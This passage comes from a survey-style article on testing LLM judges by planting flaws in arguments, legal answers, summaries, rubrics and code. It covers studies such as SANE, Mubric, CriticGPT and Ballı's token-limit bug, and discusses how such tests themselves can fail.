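Changing "ought" to "may" in premise 2 breaks the argument, because permission to help does not create a duty to help. The altered premise is also easier to accept than the original, so a judge that checks each sentence separately might find the mutant more plausible. The same change in the conclusion does little damage, because people are presumably permitted to do what they ought to do. The weaker conclusion still follows, though it is hardly worth arguing for. An operator that replaces "ought" at random would therefore produce both serious flaws and near-equivalent mutants.

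The added sentence about saving lives is false, but premise 3 does not depend on it. A judge of accuracy should lower the argument's score, while a judge of whether the reasons support the conclusion could reasonably leave it unchanged. If the same sentence replaced premise 3, the argument would depend on a false claim, and both judges should lower the score. False moral claims are harder to plant. Some philosophers think letting a person die is as bad as killing them and others disagree, so a researcher who inserts that claim does not know whether it is a flaw.

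The clearest of the six flaws is reversing Singer's conclusion, so that people in rich countries have no duty to give. The premises support the opposite, even if the reader disagrees with Singer. This flaw is also a good test of whether a judge follows the reasoning. Many people believe the reversed conclusion, so a judge that scores arguments by whether it agrees with their conclusions might prefer the flawed version.

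However, the operator must change nothing else. If an LLM also rewrites the premises to make the text read smoothly, it could produce the argument that people have no duty to give so much, that premise 2 implies they do, and that premise 2 is therefore false. That argument is valid and is a standard objection to Singer.

### Premises that readers supply

An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an *enthymeme*. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, explain that enthymemes are common because speakers leave out what their audience already accepts, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a contribution should be no more informative than necessary. By this standard, omitting premise 1 from Singer's argument is ordinary good writing.

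The same habit can hide a weak claim. Pastor and Oostdijk cite research on Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly let disputed claims pass when a slogan only implied them, but resisted them when pilot versions stated them openly. Deleting premise 2 might likewise make Singer's argument more persuasive, even though it makes the argument worse.

Formal logic can't determine which deletions are flaws, because any argument becomes valid once the reader adds the premise that the conclusion is true if the stated premises are. A generous judge can always close a gap this way, even though a strict judge can always demand another premise. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore told their annotators to reconstruct only what a recognized pattern of reasoning, such as an appeal to authority, would require. Even with this restriction, the annotators agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516)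 on which of 1,482 political tweets contained an enthymeme.

LLM judges seem to fill gaps too. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution to a formal logic problem that drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the LLM-based judges accepted it. They were wrong to do so in a logic problem, where every step needs its rule, but people reading an essay normally fill in obvious premises. In a test based on Singer, a judge might supply premise 2 as readily as premise 1, although a single example from formal logic is weak evidence of that.

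Stahl, Düsterhus and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, created 40,089 damaged arguments by deleting premises and other parts of arguments from learners' essays, to develop programs that find and fill gaps. Their manual checks supported the claims that the deletions lowered quality and that the results read about as naturally as learners' own arguments. Pastor and Oostdijk object that a gap made by deletion is not a natural enthymeme. For testing a judge, it matters more whether readers need the deleted sentence. A researcher could ask several people who have not seen the original to write down what the argument assumes. If they all write the deleted premise and accept it, the deletion is probably harmless.

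### Planted flaws in legal arguments

Experiments that plant flaws in moral, legal or philosophical arguments appear to be rare. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks from earlier research on argumentation. In the tasks closest to planted-flaw tests, a model must identify fallacies or choose which of two unstated premises connects a reason to a claim.

The nearest match is a legal study, *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), which had LLMs play US Supreme Court justices so that lawyers could practice answering their questions. To test these simulated justices, the researchers had GPT-4o write lawyers' answers that each contained one of ten flaws, such as treating a necessary condition as sufficient, and people reviewed the answers. Another model then decided whether each justice's reply had challenged the flaw. In one answer, the lawyer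 said that a client from a majority group would "always" face discrimination, and the simulated justice asked whether that was really the lawyer's position.

The best simulators caught more than 80% of the flaws in seven of the ten types. All of them struggled with unrepresentative samples and with confusions between percentages and absolute numbers. There were only 176 answers, or about 18 of each type if the types were equally common, so if the measured rate for one type was 80%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 92%. Every answer contained a flaw, so the test didn't measure how often the simulators would wrongly criticize a sound one. This is a serious gap because the most successful prompt told them to call out even the smallest logical errors.

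In a separate test, the lawyer suddenly conceded much of the case to the other side, and the simulated justices objected less than 10% of the time. But in one reply counted as a miss, a simulated justice reminded the lawyer of the government's position "until a moment ago" and asked, "Is that still your position?" A real judge might point out the change in a similar way, so the detection criterion may have been too strict.

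In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) planted errors in legal sources rather than in arguments. They altered details such as dates and jurisdictions in the texts behind multiple-choice questions, and found that models tended to trust authoritative but false information. Their test measures whether a model reaches the right answer from a corrupted source, not how well it judges a lawyer's reasoning.

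### Rating critiques instead of planting flaws

Cooper and colleagues took a different approach and asked people to rate critiques that already varied in quality. They collected short texts that each defend a position in ethics, decision theory, politics or a similar field, along with 951 critiques of them, about half written by models. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

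- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing.
- **Single issue:** whether it keeps to one point.
- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

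Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength estimates how far it refutes the whole position. A critique that half refutes claims on which half of the position depends gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Scoring correctness separately deals with the unnecessary false sentence in Singer's argument, because under the rubric, adding a false claim to a good critique usually lowers its correctness but not its strength.

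One person, Emery Cooper, rated all but five of the critiques. To see how far other people would agree, six raters independently scored a sample of up to 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. For critiques that are reasonably clear, the distance between two sets of scores is

$$d=0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}|+0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}|+0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}|+0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}|+0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}|+0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

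where each Δ is the difference between the two scores. Identical ratings have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 1. The raters' first scores were on average 0.081 to 0.127 from the group's final average, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5, the best model. After the discussion, the raters' distances fell to between 0.058 and 0.069. Some of that convergence may be social, although the raters had instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed.

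Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail. In one case, the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This agreement is encouraging for any test on disputed questions, but there were only six raters, all working on the same project, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more.

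Raters found it harder to agree when a critique relied on intuition. One critique rested on the claim that a person born without legs is no freer to walk than a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Four raters gave it overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, and they still disagreed after discussing it. How convincing people find such an example often depends on which conclusion they already accept. Singer's drowning child also appeals to intuition, so ratings of the famine argument could partly reflect the raters' views about charity.

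### Two critiques of Aunt Dahlia

One position in the dataset is that an "ought" can be derived from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible because facts alone do not establish moral conclusions. The argument's two premises, both supposedly plain facts, are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

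Two of the critiques begin with almost the same claim, that the argument is valid but doesn't get from "is" to "ought". One then places an "ought" in the first premise, and three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The other places the "ought" in the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

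The first critique fails because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A person who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it, just as a person who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that she does. The moral commitment comes only from the claim that her beliefs are true.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 overall and full marks for correctness. In its explanation, it acknowledged that the premise describes what someone believes, but still treated the "ought" inside that belief as a moral claim made in the argument. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a verdict without thinking very much. They found that adding examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

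A researcher could have made a similar pair by planting a flaw in the good critique, changing "premise 2" to "premise 1" and deleting the explanation. Human ratings also measure how much worse one text is than the other, and in this pair the gap is nearly the whole scale. They can cover mistakes that no list of mutation operators would include, too.

Human ratings are slow to collect. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average, so the dataset's 1,458 ratings would take about 120 to 365 hours at that pace. The rater may also be wrong, as with any human labels.

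To compare models, Cooper and colleagues checked whether each one ranked critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper did. If a model reverses a pair, its loss is the difference between the two human scores, and if it ties them, its loss is half that difference. GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080 and Claude Opus 4 had 0.099, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Random scores misorder about half of the pairs, so GPT-5's loss corresponds to misordering about 23% of them, weighted by the difference in human scores. Turning on extended reasoning made little difference. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

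A judge could also score well on this dataset by recognizing from the style who wrote a critique, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The raters did not see the source, but they could often tell when an LLM had written the text. Planted flaws largely avoid this problem because the versions with and without the flaw share most of their wording. Even the Aunt Dahlia pair is an imperfect comparison, since the good critique is more than three times as long as the bad one.

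### Polish and soundness

Style can mislead less experienced professionals as well as machines. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal body and wrote rulings that looked professional. The examiners found "cardinal errors" in the legal reasoning and gave the best model 37 points out of 100. They worried that such fluent text could persuade inexperienced lawyers to accept bad arguments.

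In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared persuasiveness with success under formal rules of debate. They staged 192 debates about British government policy between 13 computer science students and nine AI systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Crowdworkers read pairs of short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgments. The AI systems took the top nine places for persuasiveness.

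The second ranking counted wins. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. A student came first by this measure, and the two systems that the crowdworkers had ranked highest fell to 13th and 14th. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models' polished rhetoric does not reliably mean their arguments are logically sound. The fall was milder than this conclusion suggests. AI systems still took second to fifth place, and their average rank was 8, compared with about 14 for the students.

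Winning under these rules is also a doubtful measure of soundness. The rules relied on each model's own judgment of whether it had conceded, so a model that rarely conceded could do well with poor arguments. The experiment covers a single topic and older models, and the researchers did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. It is evidence that people's preferences can differ from the formal results, but it does not test whether an LLM judge would prefer a polished argument with a planted flaw to a plain one without the flaw.

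*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called LoFa to test how models respond to bad arguments. A model first answers a factual question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If it answers correctly (oxygen), it is then shown the bare claim that the answer is silicon. If it rejects the claim or is unsure, it then gets up to three arguments for silicon that use a particular fallacy. One such argument is that silicon must be the most abundant element because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The score is the share of these trials in which the model has not switched to the wrong answer by the end.

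Llama 3.1 405B resisted slippery-slope arguments in 88% of trials and straw men, which misrepresent the opposing view, in 57%. It resisted equivocation, which uses one word in two senses, in only 29%. DeepSeek-V3 did much better, averaging 89% across the ten fallacies. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

LoFa measures whether a model keeps a correct answer under pressure, and a model can do that by recalling the answer without detecting the fallacy. The arguments also mix real facts with invented ones, so a model can abandon a correct answer for reasons that have little to do with logic. Shen and colleagues left out disputed questions because a model that changes its answer about the length of the school day may have moved from one reasonable opinion to another. This makes errors easy to count, but it excludes arguments like Singer's, which have no agreed answer and require a judge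 to assess the reasoning itself.

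## Generating the tests automatically and repairing rubrics with them

Class diagrams, legal answers and research papers each needed their own mutation operators, and in most of the experiments so far people had to think of them. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes how models gradually took over the rest of the work. With CheckList, a 2020 tool for testing language software, people chose which abilities to test and wrote templates, and a program filled in the blanks. For FBI, people still designed the operators, but a model applied them. Dev and colleagues' harness can run without any human check, but its list of operators is still fixed.

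### Graded damage and a statistical test

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DHP Benchmark*, kept hand-written operators but applied many of them at two strengths. For news summaries averaging 340 characters, one operator deletes 10 characters for minor damage and 50 for major damage. Another shuffles either two sentences or all of them. Others add grammatical errors or replace real names with fictional ones. The benchmark covers summaries, story endings, answers to questions and translations, with 100 texts from each of six datasets.

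A judge scores each original and each damaged copy separately on criteria such as coherence and fluency. For each criterion, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the two sets of scores. It ranks the differences between original and copy by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the rises by more than chance would explain. The test compares each judge's scores only with that judge's other scores, so a harsh judge can do as well as a lenient one.

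This gives a p-value $p_j$ for each criterion $j$. Ten language-processing experts voted on which criterion each kind of damage should affect most, and their votes became weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. The *discernment score* $D$ combines them:

$$p=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j/p_j},\qquad D=\log_{0.05}p$$

A p-value of 0.05 gives a D of 1, and 0.0025 gives a D of 2. Wang and colleagues treat a D below 1 as a failure to detect the damage.

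Most of the judges tested averaged above 1, and GPT4-Turbo did best on nearly all the tasks. Summaries of scientific articles were the hardest, and every model except GPT4-Turbo scored below 1 on at least one kind of damage to them. On translations, Llama3-8B's worst score was much lower with the experts' weights than without them, which suggests that it detected the damage but marked down the wrong criterion.

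A judge can score a D above 1 while missing most flaws, because D measures confidence that the judge reacts at all, not how often it does. Suppose a judge lowers its score for 5 of 100 damaged texts and leaves the other 95 unchanged. The usual form of the test ignores ties, so the result counts as five drops out of five, which has a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. The judge passes with a D of 1.16 and a detection rate of 5%.

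The version without expert weights is even more lenient because its published formula sets every weight to 1, so the weights no longer add up to 1. A judge with an unimpressive p-value of 0.2 on each of four criteria would get a combined p of 0.05 and a D of 1. The benchmark also has no neutral edits, and typos and shuffled sentences are weak tests of whether a judge can follow an argument.

### Deriving tests from a judge's own criterion

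A fixed list of operators works badly when judges have different criteria. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage, so a single "make it longer" operator cannot have one correct result. Ludwick and Hsiao's system, SANE, therefore has an AI agent invent the operators for each judge. The agent starts from six general requirements, such as repeatability, calibration and monotonicity, which means that adding more of a quality should not lower the score for it. The process has four steps:

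1. The agent reads the judge's instructions, its code and some sample texts, then lists the abilities its criterion requires. A judge of toxicity, for example, must recognize insults that contain no swear words.
2. For each ability, the agent writes operators and states how each should affect the score. Adding belittling language should not lower the toxicity score.
3. The agent applies each operator to real texts. In one case, the original describes a neighborhood energy program. The altered version adds that the local association functions "at roughly the level of a daycare room" and needs its mail in large print, with pictures.
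4. A panel of three GPT-5.2 runs votes on whether the operator suits the criterion, whether the altered text carries it out, and whether the expected effect applies to this case.

A case is valid only if it passes all three checks. If at least six of ten sampled cases are valid, the operator and its valid cases become a validated *test family*. Separate checks help to locate failures, because the agent can apply a sensible operator badly, and even a correctly applied operator can produce an equivalent mutant.

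The expected effects can be too weak, however. In the toxicity example, the judge passes if

$$s_{\text{altered}}\ge s_{\text{original}}-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for noise. A judge that doesn't notice the insult and leaves its score unchanged meets this condition. The test catches only judges that find the insulting version *less* toxic, so other tests would have to catch the more likely mistake.

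Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness on five judges, which scored summaries for faithfulness to the source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 generated the tests for both systems, and nobody edited them.

| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings of an operator with a judge | 133 | 35 |
| Pairings that suited the judge's criterion | 108 | 25 |
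| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that exposed a fault | 31 | 10 |

SANE produced 3.7 times as many validated families as the harness because it tried more pairings. About 58% of its pairings survived validation, compared with 60% of the harness's 35, which came from trying the same seven operators on every judge. SANE's advantage shrinks under stricter validation. If all ten sampled cases must be valid, SANE has 22 families, 8 of which expose a fault, and the harness has 14, 7 of which do. SANE has a clearer advantage in coverage, since it found faults in all five judges and the harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity.

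More tests are useful only if they distinguish good judges from bad ones. To check this, Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models as judges of faithfulness by the share of tests they passed. They compared this ranking with one from FaithBench, a set of summaries that people had labeled faithful or unfaithful. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness.

This is the best evidence that the generated tests measure something real. With only 11 models, though, the true correlation could be from about 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and from about −0.5 to 0.66 for the harness. SANE also had 165 valid faithfulness cases to the harness's 55, so its pass rates were less noisy, which may explain part of the difference. Ludwick and Hsiao tested the ranking only for faithfulness, a fairly factual criterion. No person checked whether GPT-5.2 was right about which tests were valid, and validity is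 harder to judge for an argument than for a summary that can be checked against its source.

### Repairing a rubric with mutants

When a test exposes a weak judge, a developer can change the model, the prompt or the rubric. *MUBRIC* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric. There is room to improve rubrics, since adding one had made GPT-4-Turbo catch fewer of FBI's errors, and medical rubrics often had no criterion for the altered fact. Mubric treats the rubric as the test set in mutation testing, so a mutant that survives, meaning the rubric doesn't catch it, shows what the rubric fails to cover.

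The operators come from real answers. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 tasks, each with a preferred answer and a worse one, and had an LLM list what was wrong with the worse answer. The LLM then grouped similar defects into 201 reusable operators. One of them, for instance, keeps the final answer but inserts an invalid step in the reasoning. For each new task, Mubric goes through this loop:

1. The judge drafts a rubric from the task description, and another model writes a reference answer.
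2. A model picks suitable operators and applies each one separately to the reference answer. Another check discards any mutant that lacks the intended defect or is no worse than the reference.
3. The judge scores the reference answer and the mutants with the draft rubric.
4. If a mutant loses too few points, a model revises the rubric. The judge scores the same mutants again, and Mubric keeps the revision only if it penalizes them better.

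Each rubric item has a score from 0 to 4, and the weighted total runs from 0 to 100. The judge has caught the defect if

$$\text{drop in total}\ge 8\quad\text{or}\quad\text{largest drop on one item}\ge 2$$

The second condition is there because a defect that affects one item may barely change the total. If an item has 1/17 of the total weight, a fall from 4 to 2 on that item lowers the total by only about three points. When neither threshold is met, the judge scores the mutant three more times, and the majority result determines whether the judge really missed the defect.

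In one published example, the question is how many words people speak on Earth each day. The reference answer assumes six billion speakers who each talk for an hour at 130 words a minute, which makes 7,800 words per person and about 47 trillion in total. The mutant changes 7,800 to 78,000 but leaves the total at 47 trillion, when it should now be 468 trillion.

The judge gave both the reference answer and the mutant 100, even though the draft rubric already required consistent arithmetic with "no major calculation errors". The revised item requires each intermediate calculation to be correct and the final estimate to follow from them. After this change, the mutant's score for the item fell from 4 to 0 and its total fell to 82.35, while the reference answer still scored 100. The 17.65-point loss is consistent with the item having a weight of 3 out of 17.

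So the draft rubric already had a relevant criterion here, but the judge failed to apply it until more specific wording led it to check the steps. In another example, a mutant of a tahini recipe falsely claimed that toasting sesame seeds removes all their oil, and the draft had no item covering the accuracy of such explanations. Mubric added one, which, together with a revised item about quantities, lowered the mutant's score from 100 to 87.5.

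### Whether the repaired rubrics judge better

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on 703 other tasks in science, programming, instruction-following and conversation. Each task had a preferred answer and a worse one, and a rubric was right if the preferred answer scored higher. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as judges, Mubric's rubrics were right 57.27% of the time. The best of six other methods was MRRG, which combines criteria from several simulated evaluators and was right 49.78% of the time.

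A rubric presumably gets no credit when it gives both answers the same score, which could explain why these figures are below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Part of Mubric's lead may therefore come from producing fewer ties.

Much of the lead also comes from one set of 129 conversation tasks, where, with GPT-5.4-mini, Mubric was right 63% of the time and MRRG 31%. Without those tasks, the published percentages imply a lead of only three or four points. Mubric also used the stronger GPT-5.4 for its mutants and revisions, while the other methods wrote their rubrics with the weaker model that served as the judge.

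Comparing versions of Mubric itself gives a better idea of what the mutants contribute. These results are for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite only:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Draft rubric, no revision | 47.94% |
| Revised without mutants | 45.38% |
| Revised with operators invented for each task | 44.24% |
| Full Mubric | 51.78% |

The loop improves the draft by nearly four points, or about 27 tasks. GPT-5.4 made the rubrics worse when it revised them without seeing any mutants, so the stronger model alone does not explain the gain. Inventing operators for each task also gave worse results than leaving the draft unrevised. This is a reason for caution about generated tests in general, although SANE's agent follows a much more detailed procedure and tests judges without revising them.

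The exact thresholds seem to matter little. Yang and colleagues tried seven combinations on the 129 conversation tasks, and six gave the same accuracy. Perhaps most of the missed defects don't lower the score at all, as in the arithmetic example, so any threshold would flag them.

### Critics trained on inserted errors

Researchers can also use planted flaws to train the judging model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this for code at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the damaged code, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT.

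Ratings were more reliable when raters knew where the bug was. OpenAI explains that the person who had inserted a bug could easily tell whether a critique caught it. Raters agreed more often about code with a known bug than about ordinary code. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. On code with natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

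The team also tried the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer with the critique, the problem substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of answers first rated flawless. This comparison is biased toward the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and its critique may have swayed the reviewer.

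*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes a related approach for prose, training a scoring model on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality, such as accuracy. It adds neutral pairs labeled as ties, some of which match two answers with a question that neither addresses. These pairs teach the model not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant, so neutral edits serve as training data as well as a control.

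*HalluPeer* (2026) trains detectors to find false statements planted in peer reviews. The best evidence that they also catch real mistakes comes from 1,161 genuine conference reviews, in which people had found 20 false statements. The detector caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If each statement was in a different review, there were about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of the flagged reviews contained a real error. The detector could reduce the number of reviews a person has to check, but a person would still have to check the flagged ones.

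Another recent critic was trained without planted errors. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 criticisms of real conference papers, written by people or by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 judged whether each one had correct premises and whether it raised a serious concern about a main claim. Only 27% met both standards. They then trained a small model on these data, rewarding it for making good criticisms and for covering the known ones.

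Its F1 score, which combines those two goals, was 45.1, compared with 39.1 for Claude Opus 5. Opus covered more of the known criticisms, 74% to 51%, but a smaller share of its own criticisms were good. The training also helped with other kinds of text. The share of known problems the small model found rose from 15% to 37% when it reviewed legal contracts and from 78% to 90% when it gave feedback on stories. Ryu and colleagues did not train a matching critic on planted errors, so the results don't show which kind of data works better.

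### Fitting the judge to the operators

A judge or rubric improved with planted flaws may learn to catch only those flaws. McAleese and colleagues saw signs of this in a version of CriticGPT, which did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones because it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of research on detecting false statements by models, warns more generally that artificial errors reflect the procedure that made them, so success on them may not carry over to natural ones.

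Making the planted errors realistic may not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to notice arithmetic errors inserted into worked multiplication problems. The program that inserted the errors could reproduce 99% of the mistakes that a version of gemma-3 made on its own. After training, gemma-3 recognized 83% of the inserted errors but only 20% of its natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, another model recognized 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. The program inserted errors at random points, whereas natural mistakes depend on what came before them. These models were tiny and were correcting their own kind of work, so a large model that judges essays may generalize better.

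One of Mubric's revisions shows how a rubric can become fitted to a particular mutant. The task was to write a web page that accepts a job title and a city and displays them on a result page. The mutant returned the user to the input form instead. The revised item requires the code to show the result page "rather than returning the user to the input form", which almost describes the planted bug. Yang and colleagues told the model to write general requirements, and this item is still reasonable, but it probably catches few other mistakes.

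The retest inside the loop cannot reveal this problem because it uses the mutants that prompted the revision. The 703 separate tasks are a much better check because they contain real differences between answers and none of the operators came from them. Their results suggest that the repairs have some general value, but don't show whether a repaired rubric catches kinds of planted flaw that weren't used to repair it.

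None of these studies tests that by holding out some operators. McAleese and colleagues held out some inserted bugs for testing, but contractors had made them the same way as the training bugs. *HalluPeer* had two other models plant the test errors, and its detectors did almost as well, but the error categories stayed the same. DHP and SANE repair nothing, so the question arises only if a developer uses their tests to improve a judge.

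Mubric's operators would suit such an experiment because they are already sorted by type. Yang and colleagues could leave out the 34 operators that omit something when repairing the rubrics, then measure how many omissions the repaired rubrics catch. Adding a few neutral paraphrases of the reference answer would show whether the repaired rubrics had also become harsher on sound answers.

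## When an undetected flaw is the fault of the test

Whenever a judge misses a planted flaw, the test may be at fault instead of the judge. A developer who revises the rubric in response is assuming that the edited argument deserved a lower score. If the edit did no harm, the judge was right not to lower the score, and the revision teaches it to penalize harmless edits.

### How a test can fail

The argument for closing the cracked bridge can illustrate five ways this happens. The details are invented.

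| What went wrong | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The edit does no harm | The researcher deletes the premise that a cracked girder can break, which every engineer knows | A good judge keeps its score and fails the test |
| The base text already had a flaw | The engineers in the original inspected a different bridge | A good judge gives both versions the same low score |
| The generator did not plant the flaw, or undid it | A model deletes the premise, then calls the crack "unsafe under ordinary traffic" | There is no flaw left to find |
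| The matcher misread the judge's report | The judge asks why a crack should mean closure, and the matcher doesn't connect this with the missing premise | A real catch counts as a miss |
| One model family wrote, checked and judged the flaw | The model that approves the mutants is also the judge | The detection rate may be far too high or too low |

Most sets of mutants that people have checked contain harmless edits. Dycke and Gurevych's annotators thought that about one edit in ten left the paper as sound as before, and Nguyen and colleagues found in their audit that 7 of 40 planted errors were harmless or ambiguous. The problem predates LLM judges. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) acknowledges that some artificial errors are impossible to correct because they fit the context as well as the original words do. For example, a reader can't tell that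 a program has changed "they bought a boat" to "they bought a coat".

Flaws already in the base text distort the results most when a critic makes only a few comments. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* did not assess the existing flaws in its ten papers, so a system that concentrated on those would score worse than one that concentrated on the planted flaws. A generator asked for fluent text as well as a flaw may also remove the flaw, since the easiest way to make a broken argument read smoothly is to repair it.

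Teo and colleagues describe a matching failure. An author had withdrawn a paper because of "a flaw in Lemma 9". The AI reviewer objected that the paper had not convincingly established Lemmas 7 and 9, "particularly the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9". The LLM that compared reviews with withdrawal notices counted this as a miss. On planted errors, the same matching model recognized 86.8% of the reviewer's correct catches, so a true detection rate of 80% would be measured as about 69%.

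Using one model family throughout can bias the results in either direction. If the judge's own model screens the mutants and keeps only those it rates as worse, the judge will later catch most of them, because the screening has removed the flaws it tends to miss. FLAWS instead discarded every error that its author model could find, which lowered the detection rates.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested for a related problem, favoritism in matching. Their panel had one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and eight of the reviewers they tested used a model from just one of those companies. Panel members showed no sign of favoring their own company's reviewers. They credited those reviewers with 1.4 percentage points fewer catches than the other two members did in astrophysics, and 0.2 points fewer in machine learning. The test can't show whether the models that planted the errors, which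 came from Anthropic and Google, shared blind spots with the reviewers.

### A bias that came from a five-token limit

Ballı found the most thoroughly documented failure of this kind in his own data and reported it in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (July 2026). He studied three judges, DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM. Each judge saw a short text with a true answer and a false one, and had to pick the true one. DeepSeek had written the answers for the Turkish texts, and the English pairs came from an existing benchmark, HaluEval.

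GLM picked the true answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% of the time in Turkish. The gap seemed reliable because it had already appeared with 50 Turkish pairs, and with 500 the confidence interval for the Turkish result was 60% to 68%. Ballı also found a plausible cause in GLM's technical reports, which suggested that the model's training had included relatively little text in languages other than Chinese and English. Ballı then had Gemini write the Turkish answers instead, and GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which seemed to reveal an interaction between the writing model and the judging model.

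None of these effects was real. The program used the same five-token limit for judging and for writing (a token is a word or part of a word). That is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut DeepSeek's answers off after about two words. Gemini's answers went through a different part of the program, which had no such limit.

Ballı discovered this by reading the raw answers. Of DeepSeek's false answers, 81.0% began with conversational filler such as the Turkish for "of course" and broke off, 12.2% repeated the true answer word for word, and the other 6.8% were fragments of other kinds. Where the two answers were identical, no judge could have chosen correctly except by luck. Ballı then raised the limit, told the model not to use filler, and ran the test again:

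| | Five-token limit | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed false answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of a false answer | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM picks the true answer | 61% of 200 pairs | 100% of 80 pairs |

The 32-point gap is gone, but a small weakness in Turkish could remain, because a perfect result on 80 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy of about 95%.

A second result held only in part. Ballı had also shown judges the same true answer twice, once as plain text and once with a bullet point in front, and asked which was more faithful. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version of one- or two-word answers 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish, but 81% of the time for Turkish answers of 16 words or more. GLM's preference for bullets fell from about 90% to 65% as answers got longer, while Gemini almost never chose them. The judges do have preferences about style, but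 the strength of those preferences depended on answer length, and for DeepSeek so did their direction. The preferences had looked independent of language because the cut-off Turkish answers happened to be as short as HaluEval's.

This is one fault in one project, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such faults are. Ballı also acknowledges not inspecting HaluEval's items by hand.

### Which faults a program can find

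In software testing, a *test oracle* is a procedure for deciding whether an output is correct. Ballı argues that mutants made by a fixed rule have an oracle that is easy to run, unlike flaws written by an LLM. If a rule replaces the first number in a sentence, a program can compare the new sentence with the original and confirm that they differ. To show this, Ballı wrote such a rule for 50 Turkish sentences and made it silently skip some of them. The comparison correctly identified the 30 changed sentences and the 20 unchanged ones.

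The demonstration is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that compares strings will find identical ones. It would also have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that repeated the true answer, and counting words would have revealed most of the rest. The mistake was partly one of interpretation, because Ballı had noticed the two-word average before reading the answers but explained it away, reasoning that very short answers would be hardest for the weakest judge.

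Comparing strings also can't show that an edit does harm. It would pass "they bought a coat" and the deletion of a premise that every reader would fill in. Zubeldia and colleagues used stricter mechanical checks, such as requiring that the passage to be replaced occur exactly once in the paper, but their planted errors still included "affect" for "effect".

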